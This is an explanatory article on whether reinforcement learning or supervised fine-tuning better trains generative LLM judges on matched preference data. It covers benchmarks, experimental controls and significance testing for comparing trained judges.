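# Reinforcement learning versus supervised fine-tuning for generative judges trained on the same data

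## Generative judges and the two ways of training them

A generative judge is a language model that reads a question and two or more answers, writes a critique, and names the best answer. Developers use these judges to compare AI systems, pick the best of several draft replies, and supply the reward when training other models. A large general-purpose model can do the job from a prompt alone, but small models need training to do it well.

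Two kinds of training are common. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the judge learns to reproduce critiques and verdicts from another source. In reinforcement learning (RL), the judge writes its own critiques and an algorithm reinforces the ones that end in the right verdict. Both methods can start from the same model and the same labelled comparisons, so researchers can study what RL adds. Much of a trained judge's accuracy might instead come from the critiques it copied, the data, the starting model, or learning to state a verdict in the required format.

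### The judging task

The training data consists of preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt, two answers to it, and a label that marks one answer as better. The standard names for the two answers are "chosen" and "rejected", which Lambert (2026) uses in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Labels come from people who vote for the answer they prefer, from programs that check a sum or run some code, or from a larger language model. Whatever its source, the label is a single bit that records which answer was judged better, but not why.

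The older way to learn from such labels is the scalar reward model, which outputs only a number. Its builders take a language model and attach a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the last word into a score $r$. The model scores each answer separately. Training then assumes that the probability of one answer beating the other depends only on the gap between their scores (the Bradley-Terry model), and minimises the loss on the right:

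$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma(r_c - r_r), \qquad L = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Scores of 2.1 and 1.4, for example, give the first answer a 67% chance of winning. But nobody can see where the numbers come from. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes a case with three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat. A reward model gave 4.48 to the correct one, 4.47 to a copy with one wrong word ("entanglement" instead of "superposition"), and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong one.

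A generative judge gets the prompt and both answers together, along with instructions, and replies in ordinary text. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, a paper on judges for reasoning problems, write its output as $o = \{c, j\}$: a critique $c$ followed by a judgment $j$, which is either A or B. Here is an invented example. The question is how many days pass between 1 March and 1 May. Answer A is "61". Answer B is "60, since two months of 30 days make 60", with a neat bulleted calendar underneath. A judge might write:

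> March has 31 days and April has 30, so the total is 61. Answer A is correct, though it shows no working. Answer B explains itself and is easier to read, but it treats both months as 30 days long and ends up one day short. A correct number matters more here than a clear layout. Better answer: A

Everything before the last line is the rationale, and the final "A" is the verdict. Some judges instead give each answer a score, and the reader compares the scores.

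Lambert says generative judges tend to trail scalar reward models on benchmarks, which is right for small models but looks too sweeping for the largest ones. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds, and GPT-4o, working from a prompt, came first with an overall score of 0.738, ahead of the best scalar model at 0.712. Among 8B models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.490 as a prompted judge, a generative critic that the company Skywork had trained scored 0.620, and Skywork's scalar reward model scored 0.693. Most experiments on judge training use models of roughly this size, which have plenty of room to improve.

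### Learning from written judgments

Supervised fine-tuning needs a target text for every pair. Call the prompt $x$, the answers $y_A$ and $y_B$, and the tokens of the target judgment $o_1, \dots, o_T$ (a token is a word or a piece of one). If $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the judge, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the next token, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid x, y_A, y_B, o_{<t})$$

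At each position, the judge has the pair and the target text so far, and the loss is high if it gave a low probability to the next token in the target. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained PandaLM, one of the first dedicated judges, with this ordinary next-token loss and no special layer for the verdict.

So the verdict, the letter A or B, contributes only one term to the summed loss. Judgments from Xu and colleagues' main judge average about 270 tokens on one benchmark. In a target of that length, the other 269 tokens train the judge to write like its teacher. A judge can lower this loss a good deal by picking up its teacher's phrasing without changing its verdicts.

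A stronger model usually writes the rationales, in which case people also call the method distillation. Wang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and discarded every judgment that changed when they swapped the two answers, which left 300,000 examples. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, used GPT-4 for 100,000 training questions. Xu and colleagues used rationales from Llama-3.1-70B to build an SFT baseline. Human rationales also exist, but they are short. Those that Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) used in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* are a sentence or two long.

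The position of the rationale also matters. JudgeLM writes its scores before its reasons, which Zhu and colleagues consider an advantage because a user in a hurry can skip the reasons. PandaLM's training targets also put the result before the reason. But a language model writes from left to right, so reasons that come after the verdict cannot influence the verdict, although they can still shape the model during training. A judge trained this way is therefore a poor stand-in for one that reasons first.

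A second method, answer-only SFT, drops the rationale and trains the judge only on the correct verdict. The sum above then reduces to one term, $-\log \pi_\theta(j^* \mid x, y_A, y_B)$, where $j^*$ is the correct letter. This method needs no teacher, only the labels that come with the preference data. The resulting judge resembles a scalar reward model because it must reach its verdict in one step, without writing out any reasoning.

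Papers use "SFT" for both answer-only and rationale training, and whether RL beats SFT can depend on which one is meant. *SageLM* (2025), on judging spoken replies, is unusual in testing the two separately, with explanations from GPT-4 in the rationale version. RL was better than answer-only SFT at scoring replies, but worse than rationale SFT. *JudgeLRM* (2025) states its main result as a gain over "SFT models of the same size", which could mean either method, so a reader could misjudge what RL had to beat.

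### Learning from the verdict alone

Outcome RL uses the same labels as answer-only SFT but lets the judge write a rationale first. For each pair the judge produces a group of judgments, with some randomness so that they differ. A short program reads the verdict off the end of each one and compares it with the label. Hong and colleagues, who describe this as the dominant way to train judges, write the reward as

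$$R = \mathbf{1}[c = c^*]$$

which is 1 if the verdict $c$ matches the label $c^*$ and 0 otherwise. No one grades the rationale.

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train the reasoning model it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). GRPO compares each of the $G$ judgments in a group with the others and gives it an "advantage":

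$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes the tokens of that judgment more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose the judge writes eight judgments of the calendar question and six end in A, the correct verdict. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25} \approx 0.433$. Each correct judgment gets an advantage of $0.25/0.433 \approx +0.58$, and each wrong one gets $-0.75/0.433 \approx -1.73$. Other splits give these advantages.

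| Correct judgments out of 8 | Mean reward | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.75 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none |

When all eight verdicts on a pair agree, whether right or wrong, every reward equals the mean and the judge learns nothing from that pair. Training therefore depends on pairs where the current judge's verdicts differ, and as the judge improves, more of the easy pairs stop contributing.

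A judge that guesses between A and B is right half the time, whereas a wrong method in a maths problem seldom gives the right number. Eight guesses all agree in only one of 128 groups on average, so a pair that the judge can't assess still produces large advantages nearly every time, and GRPO reinforces whichever rationales happened to precede a correct guess. Some of this noise should cancel out over many groups.

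Both training methods make some text more likely. Lambert reduces the RL update to a direction that makes an output more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the output was. SFT fits the same description if that number is always 1 and the text comes from a teacher. In outcome RL, the text is on-policy, meaning the current version of the judge wrote it, and the number can be negative. RL can therefore make a judgment less likely, which SFT cannot do directly. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the judge and uses a separate penalty to limit its drift from a reference model.

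Reinforcement learning takes more compute than SFT. Xu and colleagues drew 32 judgments for each of about 10,000 training pairs, or about 320,000 judgments in one pass through the data. SFT on the same data needs one written target per pair.

Most recipes add something to the basic reward. Xu and colleagues add 0.5 for a correctly formatted judgment and subtract 0.5 for a malformed one. If every judgment in a group has the right format, the bonus raises each reward and the group mean by the same 0.5 and cancels out of the advantage, so it affects training only while the judge still sometimes breaks the format. Some of the early gain from RL may come from the judge learning to put its verdict where the program can read it. *J1* (2025) adds a reward that the judge earns only if it picks the right answer in both orders of presentation.

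Recipes also differ in which model RL starts from. The two J1 models started as ordinary instruction-tuned Llama models, which is a cold start. *RM-R1* (2025) describes a warm start, with distillation on synthesized reasoning followed by RL on preference data. Some methods between imitation and full RL use less compute than full RL. They include fine-tuning the judge on its own correct judgments (rejection sampling) and training it on fixed pairs of better and worse judgments (direct preference optimization, DPO).

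Outcome RL computes one advantage for the whole judgment, so every token in it gets the same credit. If one of the eight calendar judgments had claimed that March has 30 days and April 31, the total would still be 61 and the verdict still A, so the false sentence would earn the same +0.58 as the true one in a neighbouring judgment. Hong and colleagues are most concerned about the tokens where a judge chooses its criteria, which in the example are accuracy or layout. In 102 judgments that they analysed, naming and defining criteria took up about a sixth of the text, and outcome RL can't credit that part separately. The reward also doesn't use annotators' reasons for preferring an answer, even where they wrote them down. Rationale SFT, by contrast, gives every token its own target, but the loss doesn't check whether the teacher was right.

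### The test sets

Eight test sets recur in the experiments. They differ in who decided the right answer and in how they treat the order of the two answers, which has a large effect on the scores. A generative judge reads the two answers in sequence, and many judges favour one position. Scalar reward models don't have this problem because they score each answer separately. Random guessing scores 50% if each pair counts once, but 25% if a pair counts only when the judge gets it right in both orders, a measure that Xu and colleagues call consistent accuracy. A judge that always picks the first answer has a consistent accuracy of zero.

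Two of the sets present each pair in both orders and count a verdict that flips with the order as wrong. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) has 350 pairs of one correct and one subtly incorrect answer, all by GPT-4o, to hard questions in general knowledge (154 pairs), reasoning (98), mathematics (56) and coding (42). With so few pairs, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so gaps of two or three points between judges deserve little weight. *ReasoningJudgeBench*, which Xu and colleagues built by the same method, has 1,483 pairs in four groups: mathematics, multi-step questions, specialist subjects and everyday reasoning.

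RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB count each comparison once, and their accuracy formulas don't require a second run with the answers swapped. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, covering chat, harder chat with trick questions, safety, and reasoning. RM-Bench has about 1,300 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety. Liu and colleagues wrote each right and wrong answer in three styles, from terse to long and heavily formatted, and their "hard" accuracy covers the cases where the wrong answer has the showier style. RMB has more than 18,000 pairs from 49 kinds of real use, and also tests whether a judge can rank the best answer above every other answer in a list. Its labels come from GPT-4's scores, which agreed with human annotators on 75% of a sample of helpfulness pairs and 78% of harmlessness pairs, so a judge that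 scores far above those figures may be matching GPT-4's preferences more than people's.

JudgeLM and PandaLM are both judges and test sets. The JudgeLM set holds 5,000 comparisons of answers from 2023-era models. Zhu and colleagues rechecked its labels by hand, but their main results still treat GPT-4's annotations as correct, which favours any judge that learned from GPT-4. They report agreement and F1 (a blend of precision and recall) for one answer order, and separately report how consistent the verdicts are when the order is swapped. The PandaLM set has about 1,000 pairs labelled by three human annotators, and it allows ties. When Wang and colleagues used their judge to rank models, they ran each pair in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as a tie, which is more lenient than JudgeBench's rule.

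PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) has been used under both rules. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) combined 16,038 human votes from the public website Chatbot Arena with pairs of correct and incorrect answers from five existing benchmarks. They showed judges each of these pairs in a single random order, and GPT-4o-mini scored 81% on mathematics. Xu and colleagues later required both orders, using a prompt from the same family, and the same model scored 56%.

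## What a fair comparison must hold equal

Researchers who report that reinforcement learning improved a judge may have run either of two experiments. In a replacement experiment, they train one copy of a model with SFT and another with RL, then compare the two. In an addition experiment, they train a model on rationales, continue with RL, and compare the judge before and after the RL stage. The two experiments can give different results. RL could produce a worse judge than rationale SFT from the same starting model, yet still add several points when applied after it. It could also produce a better judge from the same start but add almost nothing to one already trained on a good teacher's rationales.

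Papers often merge the question of whether adding RL to SFT helps with the question of whether RL works better than SFT. The speech judge in *UniSRM* (2026) scored worse on average with SFT alone than with both SFT and RL. So RL added something, but the test doesn't show whether RL alone or more SFT would have done as well.

### Six versions of the judge

To answer both questions, researchers need six versions of the judge, or "arms", all built from the same starting model and the same set of preference pairs.

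| Arm | Training material | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained start | None | Shows how well the model already judges from the same prompt |
| Answer-only SFT | Pairs and correct verdicts | Shows what the labels teach without any reasoning |
| Rationale SFT | Pairs, a teacher's rationales, correct verdicts | Shows what imitation achieves |
| RL alone | Pairs and labels, with the judge's own rationales | Tests replacement |
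| Rationale SFT, then RL | Both of the above in turn | Tests addition |
| Rationale SFT, continued | Rationales for the pairs that the RL stage used | Shows what more data would have achieved without RL |

To test whether RL can replace SFT, the comparison is between RL alone and both answer-only SFT and rationale SFT. Answer-only SFT is the closest match in information because it learns from the same labels as RL. If the question is whether RL adds anything after SFT, the fair comparison is between SFT-then-RL and continued SFT, since the judge that stops after the initial rationale SFT has had less training and may have seen fewer pairs. Continued SFT is easy to leave out because someone has to write rationales for all the extra pairs.

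*Reasoning Pattern Matters* (Pang, Cao and Luo, 2025) did not compare RL with rationale SFT on the same data, which makes its results harder to interpret. Its model reads two passages from company reports and decides whether a number in each refers to the same fact. This resembles judging because a rationale leads to a verdict. Rationale SFT on 10,000 examples reached 79.2% accuracy, and RL with 100,000 more examples raised it to 90.3%. That 11-point gain could come from RL, from ten times more data, or from both. Answer-only SFT on the 100,000 examples reached only 79.8%, so the extra labels probably added little without reasoning, but the paper did not test rationale SFT on them.

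RL alone reached 88.1%. The paper's text says it was trained on the 10,000 examples, but the results table says the 100,000. In either case, it beat the SFT arm trained on the same data by more than 8 points, so the result for replacing SFT with RL holds despite the inconsistency.

The apparent gain from adding RL also depends on how weak the SFT model was. On annual reports, RL raised the F1 of the model trained on 10,000 rationales from 59.4 to 83.2, a gain of about 24 points. It raised the F1 of the model trained on only 1,000 rationales from 49.1 to 82.3, a gain of about 33 points, yet the two final models were less than a point apart.

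### What can differ when the pairs match

Rationale SFT can draw on a strong teacher's rationales, which can contain facts and checks that a small judge would never produce. Outcome RL lacks this source of knowledge, so having a teacher normally favours SFT. Poor rationales favour RL, because SFT copies whatever is in them. Pang and colleagues compared two sets of 1,000 machine-written rationales, each followed by the same RL stage. Raw reasoning traces from a large model led to an F1 of 79.4, while rationales that followed a fixed list of steps led to 83.6. They also hid the correct answer from the model that wrote the stepwise rationales, so that it couldn't skip the reasoning and argue for a known conclusion.

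RL usually gets more compute than supervised fine-tuning, but which method gets more depends on how compute is measured. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) compared GRPO with rejection sampling fine-tuning on counting problems that have a single whole-number answer. Both methods used the same 100 prompts and the same budget of 19,200 sampled answers, and GRPO scored 8.4 points higher on easy prompts and 9.2 points higher on a mixed set. On the easy prompts, however, the fine-tuned model took 6,920 optimizer steps, compared with 300 for GRPO, and trained on almost four times as many tokens.

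*Beyond On-Policy Exploration* (2026) compares RL with an SFT baseline in two ways. Both methods use the same kind of solutions from a stronger model. With equal use of these solutions, RL peaked at 89.5% accuracy and SFT at 83.2%. With equal training steps, SFT improved faster at first and RL overtook it later, so stopping early would have reversed the result.

Every arm has to start from the same model, but that model's earlier training can still bias the result. A model that already reasons at length may stop doing so when SFT trains it on short rationales, which favours RL. A worse mistake is to compare an RL judge that was warm-started by distillation with an SFT judge that wasn't, because this credits RL with any gain from the distillation.

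Prompts and answer formats mostly favor the trained models over the untrained starting model. Chaudhry ran a control that rewarded the model for stating any explicit final answer, right or wrong. Its accuracy on randomly sampled answers rose from 42.5% to 60.3%, but its accuracy fell from 67.3% to 63.7% when it always chose the most probable next token (greedy decoding). An experimenter who measured only sampled answers would have seen an 18-point improvement and missed the decline under greedy decoding.

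Reasoning length at test time can favour either side. RL-trained models often write more, which gives them more computation per answer, but a length limit cuts off more of their answers. On Chaudhry's mixed prompts, the limit cut off 8.7% of GRPO's test answers and 2.0% of the fine-tuned model's, and all of these counted as wrong. GRPO still led by 6.0 to 7.8 points when Chaudhry counted the fine-tuned model's cut-off answers as right and GRPO's as wrong. On a harder test, the limit cut off between 20% and 55% of GRPO's answers, and Chaudhry draws no conclusion from that test.

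Checkpoint selection and tuning favour whichever method gets more attempts. Chaudhry gave supervised fine-tuning (SFT) 27 tuning runs, gave GRPO one recipe, mostly borrowed from earlier work, and evaluated every run at its last step. The tuning therefore favoured SFT, which makes GRPO's win more convincing. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) has only the best SFT scores to set against the best end-of-training RL scores, with no evidence that the budgets matched, so it sensibly compares the shapes of the curves rather than the scores.

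### Two designs from 2026

Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, come close to a matched replacement experiment on abductive reasoning, which is finding the best explanation for some observations. They trained the same two starting models on the same 1,920 examples, with the same prompts and answer format, once using SFT on synthetic rationales and once using GRPO that rewarded only correctness. Averaged over 11 unfamiliar tests, SFT lowered both models' scores by about 0.4 points, while GRPO raised Qwen3-4B's score by 5.9 points and that of a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by 3.8.

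The SFT arm had the advantage of rationales written by Gemini 3.0 Flash Preview, and the researchers kept the checkpoint that did best on 480 validation examples. But Gemini saw the correct answer before it wrote, and most of its instructions asked for only three to six sentences. The GRPO models could write up to 2,048 tokens, and with four samples per prompt over five passes they would have produced about 38,000 answers. So the experiment is good evidence that GRPO beats imitating short explanations written with the answer already known. SFT might have done better with a teacher that worked through each problem without seeing the answer.

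The gains were also more uneven than the averages show. For the 7B model, accuracy on a set of 250 murder mysteries rose from 26.4% to 56.4% with GRPO. That test accounts for 30 of the 41 points that GRPO gained across all 11 tests, and the average gain on the other 10 is about 1.1 points.

The comparison in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) is less well matched, despite appearances. Its judge checks whether answers to legal questions stick to the passages supplied, and whether they decline to answer when the passages aren't enough. The judge scores each answer by the log-probability the model assigns to its text and picks the one with the higher score, without writing a critique. The researchers trained Ministral-8B on 2,540 pairs with SFT and with DPO, keeping the other settings identical. DPO here works on pairs of answers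 instead of pairs of judgments.

| Test set | Untrained | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions (373 pairs) | 56.8% | 60.3% | 72.7% |
| Legal questions (156 pairs) | 56.4% | 58.3% | 91.7% |

The SFT arm discarded the rejected answers and trained only on the chosen ones, so nothing stopped it from also raising the probability of similar bad answers. Franzone and colleagues attribute the gap between SFT and DPO to DPO's objective, which works directly on the difference between the two scores. That is probably part of the reason, but DPO also had twice as many answers to learn from.

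The legal gap may also be so large because of how the researchers evened out answer lengths. They had Ministral-8B rewrite the shorter answer in legal pairs with lopsided lengths, in both training and test data. DPO could have learned to recognise those rewrites, whereas SFT used only the ones that were chosen answers.

A generative judge reads both answers in its prompt, so even answer-only SFT uses the whole pair. The 33-point gap is therefore poor evidence about how SFT would do with a generative judge.

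### How many pairs a conclusion needs

Even a perfectly matched experiment can be too small. If a judge's true accuracy is $p$ and the test has $n$ independent pairs, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{350}} \approx 0.027$$

On JudgeBench's 350 pairs, a score of 50% has a standard error of 2.7 points, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 45% to 55%. For the 42 coding pairs alone, the standard error is 7.7 points.

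The difference between two such scores would have a standard error of 3.8 points if each judge had its own set of pairs. Two judges that take the same test tend to succeed and fail on the same items, though, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the correction:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,\text{Corr}(s_A, s_B)}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two judges' scores on each item. A correlation of 0.5 brings the standard error back down to 2.7 points.

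With right-or-wrong verdicts there is a more direct way to see this. A pair that both judges get right adds one to each total, and a pair that both get wrong adds nothing, so neither affects the gap. Only disagreements matter. McNemar's test uses just those, and *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula, where $b$ counts the pairs that only judge A gets right and $c$ those that only judge B gets right:

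$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose judge A gets 189 of the 350 pairs right (54%) and judge B gets 175 (50%). That 4-point gap could come from very different patterns of disagreement between the two judges.

| Pairs they disagree on | Only A right | Only B right | $\chi^2$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 3 | 8.45 | 0.004 |
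| 100 | 57 | 43 | 1.69 | 0.19 |

The 4-point gap is solid evidence in the first row and could easily be luck in the second. A reader who has only the two accuracies can't tell which row applies, so papers should include the disagreement counts or the verdicts themselves. In one comparison in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), two models disagreed on 241 questions and split them 121 to 120. The formula for the required test size gave about 2.4 million questions, so in practice the test can't separate the two models.

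If two judges disagree on 30% of pairs, a 350-pair test has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 8 points. Detecting a 3-point gap equally reliably would take about 2,600 pairs.

Comparing all six arms makes false positives more likely, because six judges allow 15 pairwise comparisons. If all six were equally good, 15 tests at the 5% level would still produce 0.75 false positives on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) deals with this problem. Naming the important comparisons before training helps, and Chaudhry registered three. Picking checkpoints by their test scores inflates the reported scores. The best of ten equally good checkpoints would score about 4 points too high on JudgeBench if their errors were independent. The inflation would be somewhat smaller in practice because the checkpoints share the same questions.

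These calculations don't account for variation between training runs. McNemar's test compares two finished judges, but repeating the same training recipe might produce a different judge. Chaudhry trained GRPO three times on the same easy prompts, changing only the random seed, and test accuracy ranged from 70.0% to 77.7%. Evaluating the same trained model on another machine moved its score by up to 2.3 points.

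## Reinforcement learning in place of supervised fine-tuning

In four papers from 2025, researchers trained separate SFT and RL judges on the same preference data. The RL judges scored higher in three of them, by between a fraction of a point and almost 20 points. In the fourth, the judge trained with SFT on GPT-4's rationales scored higher.

*JudgeLRM* started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its 3B sibling. Xu and colleagues built J4R on CompassJudger-7B, a model that already had training as a judge. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, used Qwen3-8B for a judge that ranks a list of answers by whatever principle the user writes down. One result from each of these three papers looks like this:

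| Starting model | Test and measure | Before training | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | PandaLM, agreement with people | 64.0 | 73.6 | 78.3 |
| CompassJudger-7B | JudgeBench, consistent accuracy | 49.1 | 42.9 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | RABench, pairs ranked correctly | 71.3 | 62.3 | 81.9 |

SFT made two of these judges worse than they were before training. The gap between RL and SFT therefore includes both the gain from RL and the loss from SFT, and separating them requires the score before training.

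### Scores first, reasons afterwards

JudgeLRM trained both its RL and SFT judges on JudgeLM's training set, in which GPT-4 had scored each answer from 1 to 10. It trained the RL judges by applying GRPO directly to the instruction-tuned model, with one pass through the data. The reward for each judgment was the sum of four component rewards.

| Reward | Amount |
|---|---|
| Format | 1 if the layout is right, −0.5 if a score falls outside 1–10, −1 for severe errors |
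| Ordering | 2 if the scores order the answers as GPT-4's do (ties included), −1.5 if not |
| Closeness | 1 if both scores equal GPT-4's, 0.6 if the ordering is right and the two errors add up to 2 or less, otherwise 0 |
| Margin | 0.2 if the ordering is right and the gap between the scores is at least as wide as GPT-4's |

Suppose GPT-4 scored two responses 8 and 5. A well-formatted judgment that scores them 9 and 5 receives a reward of 1 + 2 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 3.8, while one that scores them 5 and 6 receives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. This reward carries more information than the single bit that outcome RL normally uses, but the SFT targets also contain GPT-4's scores, so neither method had better labels.

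The results below give F1 and agreement, which is the share of verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie) that match the label.

| Test and size | F1 before | F1 SFT | F1 RL | Agreement before | Agreement SFT | Agreement RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM, 3B | 71.23 | 75.05 | 84.61 | 72.29 | 83.58 | 83.72 |
| JudgeLM, 7B | 78.28 | 83.06 | 84.73 | 76.85 | 82.00 | 83.74 |
| PandaLM, 3B | 51.57 | 66.10 | 72.12 | 68.50 | 70.57 | 77.68 |
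| PandaLM, 7B | 59.81 | 67.98 | 75.05 | 63.96 | 73.57 | 78.28 |

*JudgeLRM* reports an average F1 gain of 8.14% over SFT. The four gaps in the table average 6.1 points, or 8.6% in relative terms. The largest, 9.6 points between the 3B judges on the JudgeLM set, is suspicious because the two judges agree with GPT-4 almost equally often. For five of the six Qwen results on that set, F1 is exactly the harmonic mean of the reported precision and recall. The exception is the 3B SFT judge, whose precision of 75.25 and recall of 76.12 would give an F1 of 75.68, but the paper reports 75.05. That judge was probably scored with a different kind of averaging that gives more weight to rare verdicts such as ties.

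F1 is also unstable on PandaLM. When the researchers added a small reward for longer reasoning, the 7B judge's F1 fell from 75.05 to 71.34 while its agreement stayed at 78.28. Agreement is therefore the safer measure, and RL's lead over SFT in agreement is 0.1 and 1.7 points on JudgeLM but 7.1 and 4.7 points on PandaLM. The PandaLM gains are more valuable because its labels come from people. With about 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the difference is at most about 2 points, so chance in the selection of test questions is unlikely to explain these gains. Chance variation in training still could, because the paper gives only one result per arm.

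The SFT judge also learned to give scores before explaining them, because Zhu and colleagues designed its training targets in that order. This handicap has little to do with imitation itself. One PandaLM item asks for study notes on the history of the USA. The first answer keeps repeating that the country had a tumultuous history, and the second lists 14 dated events. The SFT judge opened with "5,5" and then remarked that the response was repetitive. The RL judge worked through both answers, noticed that the first dates the country's founding to 1775, and ended with scores of 2 and 9. The human annotators had also preferred the second answer.

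The experiment changes both the training method and the order of the judgment, because only the RL judge reasons before it scores, in judgments of up to 2,048 tokens. The obvious control would be a third judge, trained by SFT on GPT-4's judgments with the reasons moved before the scores, but the paper doesn't include one. Its results are decent evidence that RL beats score-first SFT, but little evidence about how RL compares with SFT that puts the reasons first.

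The extra reward terms also account for a good part of the lead over SFT. Without the closeness and margin rewards, the 7B judge is rewarded only for format and ordering, which is close to plain outcome RL. Its agreement on PandaLM was then 75.78 and its F1 was 70.36, which cuts the lead from 4.7 to 2.2 points in agreement and from 7.1 to 2.4 points in F1. A 2.2-point difference in agreement on 1,000 pairs could easily be chance.

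The choice of starting model mattered at least as much as the choice of method. JudgeLM-7B, which Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned from an older model on the same training set, reached 65.07 agreement on PandaLM. Qwen2.5-7B, also trained with SFT, reached 73.57, which is 8.5 points higher.

### Does SFT fail where judging needs reasoning?

*JudgeLRM* attributes RL's advantage to reasoning, which judging requires and SFT doesn't teach. The researchers sorted PandaLM's questions into five domains, estimated the share in each that needs reasoning to judge, and plotted that share against the gain in F1 from SFT. Their evidence is the line through those five points. The appendix gives the scores behind the plot, so the RL judge's gains over the untrained model can also be calculated.

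| Domain | Pairs | Needs reasoning | F1 gain from SFT | F1 gain from RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office software | 105 | 6.7% | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Social networking | 104 | 11.5% | 8.4 | 10.1 |
| Search | 108 | 18.5% | 14.1 | 16.4 |
| Everyday utilities | 190 | 24.2% | 3.6 | 7.9 |
| Entertainment | 195 | 28.7% | 5.6 | 10.1 |

The F1 gain from SFT falls by 0.41 points for each percentage-point increase in the reasoning share. With five domains, chance alone would produce a slope at least that steep, in either direction, about one time in six. The gain from RL also falls, by 0.21 points, so if the slope is evidence that SFT struggles with reasoning, it is also evidence, though weaker, that RL does.

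A second plot in the paper is more convincing. RL's lead over SFT grows from nothing in office software to 4.5 points in entertainment, and the share of questions in each domain that need reasoning explains 95% of the variation in that lead. But with 100 to 200 pairs in a domain, each score has a standard error of roughly 3 to 5 points, so the leads should scatter by several points around any line. They scatter by only about half a point, so the close fit must be partly luck.

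The shares of items classified as needing reasoning are also questionable. They come from a prompt that asks for a rating from 1 to 10, and the paper counts 5 or more as needing reasoning. One item asks for a solution to $x^3 - 4x^2 + 6x - 24 = 0$, and the two answers are $x = 2$ and $x = 0$. It was rated 3 because $x = 2$ was said to be correct and easy to check. In fact, $x = 2$ gives −20, and the real solution is $x = 4$, so the item was classified as not needing reasoning because of a math error. The human annotators called the pair a tie, since both answers are wrong.

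RL may still help most on hard judgments, but JudgeLRM's own two test sets contain few of them. When Xu and colleagues ran JudgeLRM-7B on JudgeBench, it scored 33.71, below the 38.86 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not been trained as a judge. On ReasoningJudgeBench, JudgeLRM-7B scored 11.87 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 30.21. JudgeLRM-7B had systematic problems with its output format in these tests, so the scores understate its judgment by an unknown amount, but they don't support the idea that RL gave it a general ability to reason about answers.

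### When fine-tuning makes a judge worse

To target hard judgments, Xu and colleagues had Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.3 models answer mathematics problems and logical reading questions, then paired correct answers with incorrect ones. For the SFT arm, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote 20 judgments of each pair, and the researchers trained on one that reached the correct verdict. If all 20 were right or all 20 were wrong, the researchers trained on the verdict alone and removed the request for reasoning from the prompt. The SFT arm therefore mixes rationale SFT with answer-only SFT.

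The RL arm most comparable to the SFT judge used ordinary GRPO, with the correct answer placed first half the time. (The algorithm that Xu and colleagues propose trains on both orders together and does better.) Of JudgeBench's 350 pairs, the starting model got 172 right in both orders, the SFT judge 150 and the GRPO judge 182. GRPO beat SFT by 32 pairs, but 22 of those are because SFT made the model worse, and GRPO improved on the starting model by only 10. By McNemar's test, a lead of 10 is significant at the 5% level only if the GRPO judge and the starting model disagree on 20 pairs or fewer, and they probably disagree on more.

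ReasoningJudgeBench has about four times as many pairs as JudgeBench, so its results are firmer. Consistent accuracy was 37.69% before training. SFT lowered it to 32.97%, a loss of about 70 pairs, while GRPO raised it to 41.34%, a gain of about 54. The GRPO gain would be statistically significant even if the original and GRPO-trained judges disagreed on 700 pairs, but its size depends on the training setup. Xu and colleagues also ran GRPO with every training pair included twice, once in each order, and scored 38.84% with 16 judgments per input and 42.01% with 32. Ordinary GRPO therefore added between 1.2 and 4.3 percentage points on ReasoningJudgeBench, and between 2.0 and 2.9 on JudgeBench.

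The paper also reports how often each judge picked the same answer in both orders, and this changes the picture considerably. If a judge's choice flips when the answers swap places, it is right in exactly one of the two runs. Assuming that every run ended in a readable verdict, its average accuracy in a single order is

$$\text{single-order accuracy} = \text{right in both orders} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share that flips})$$

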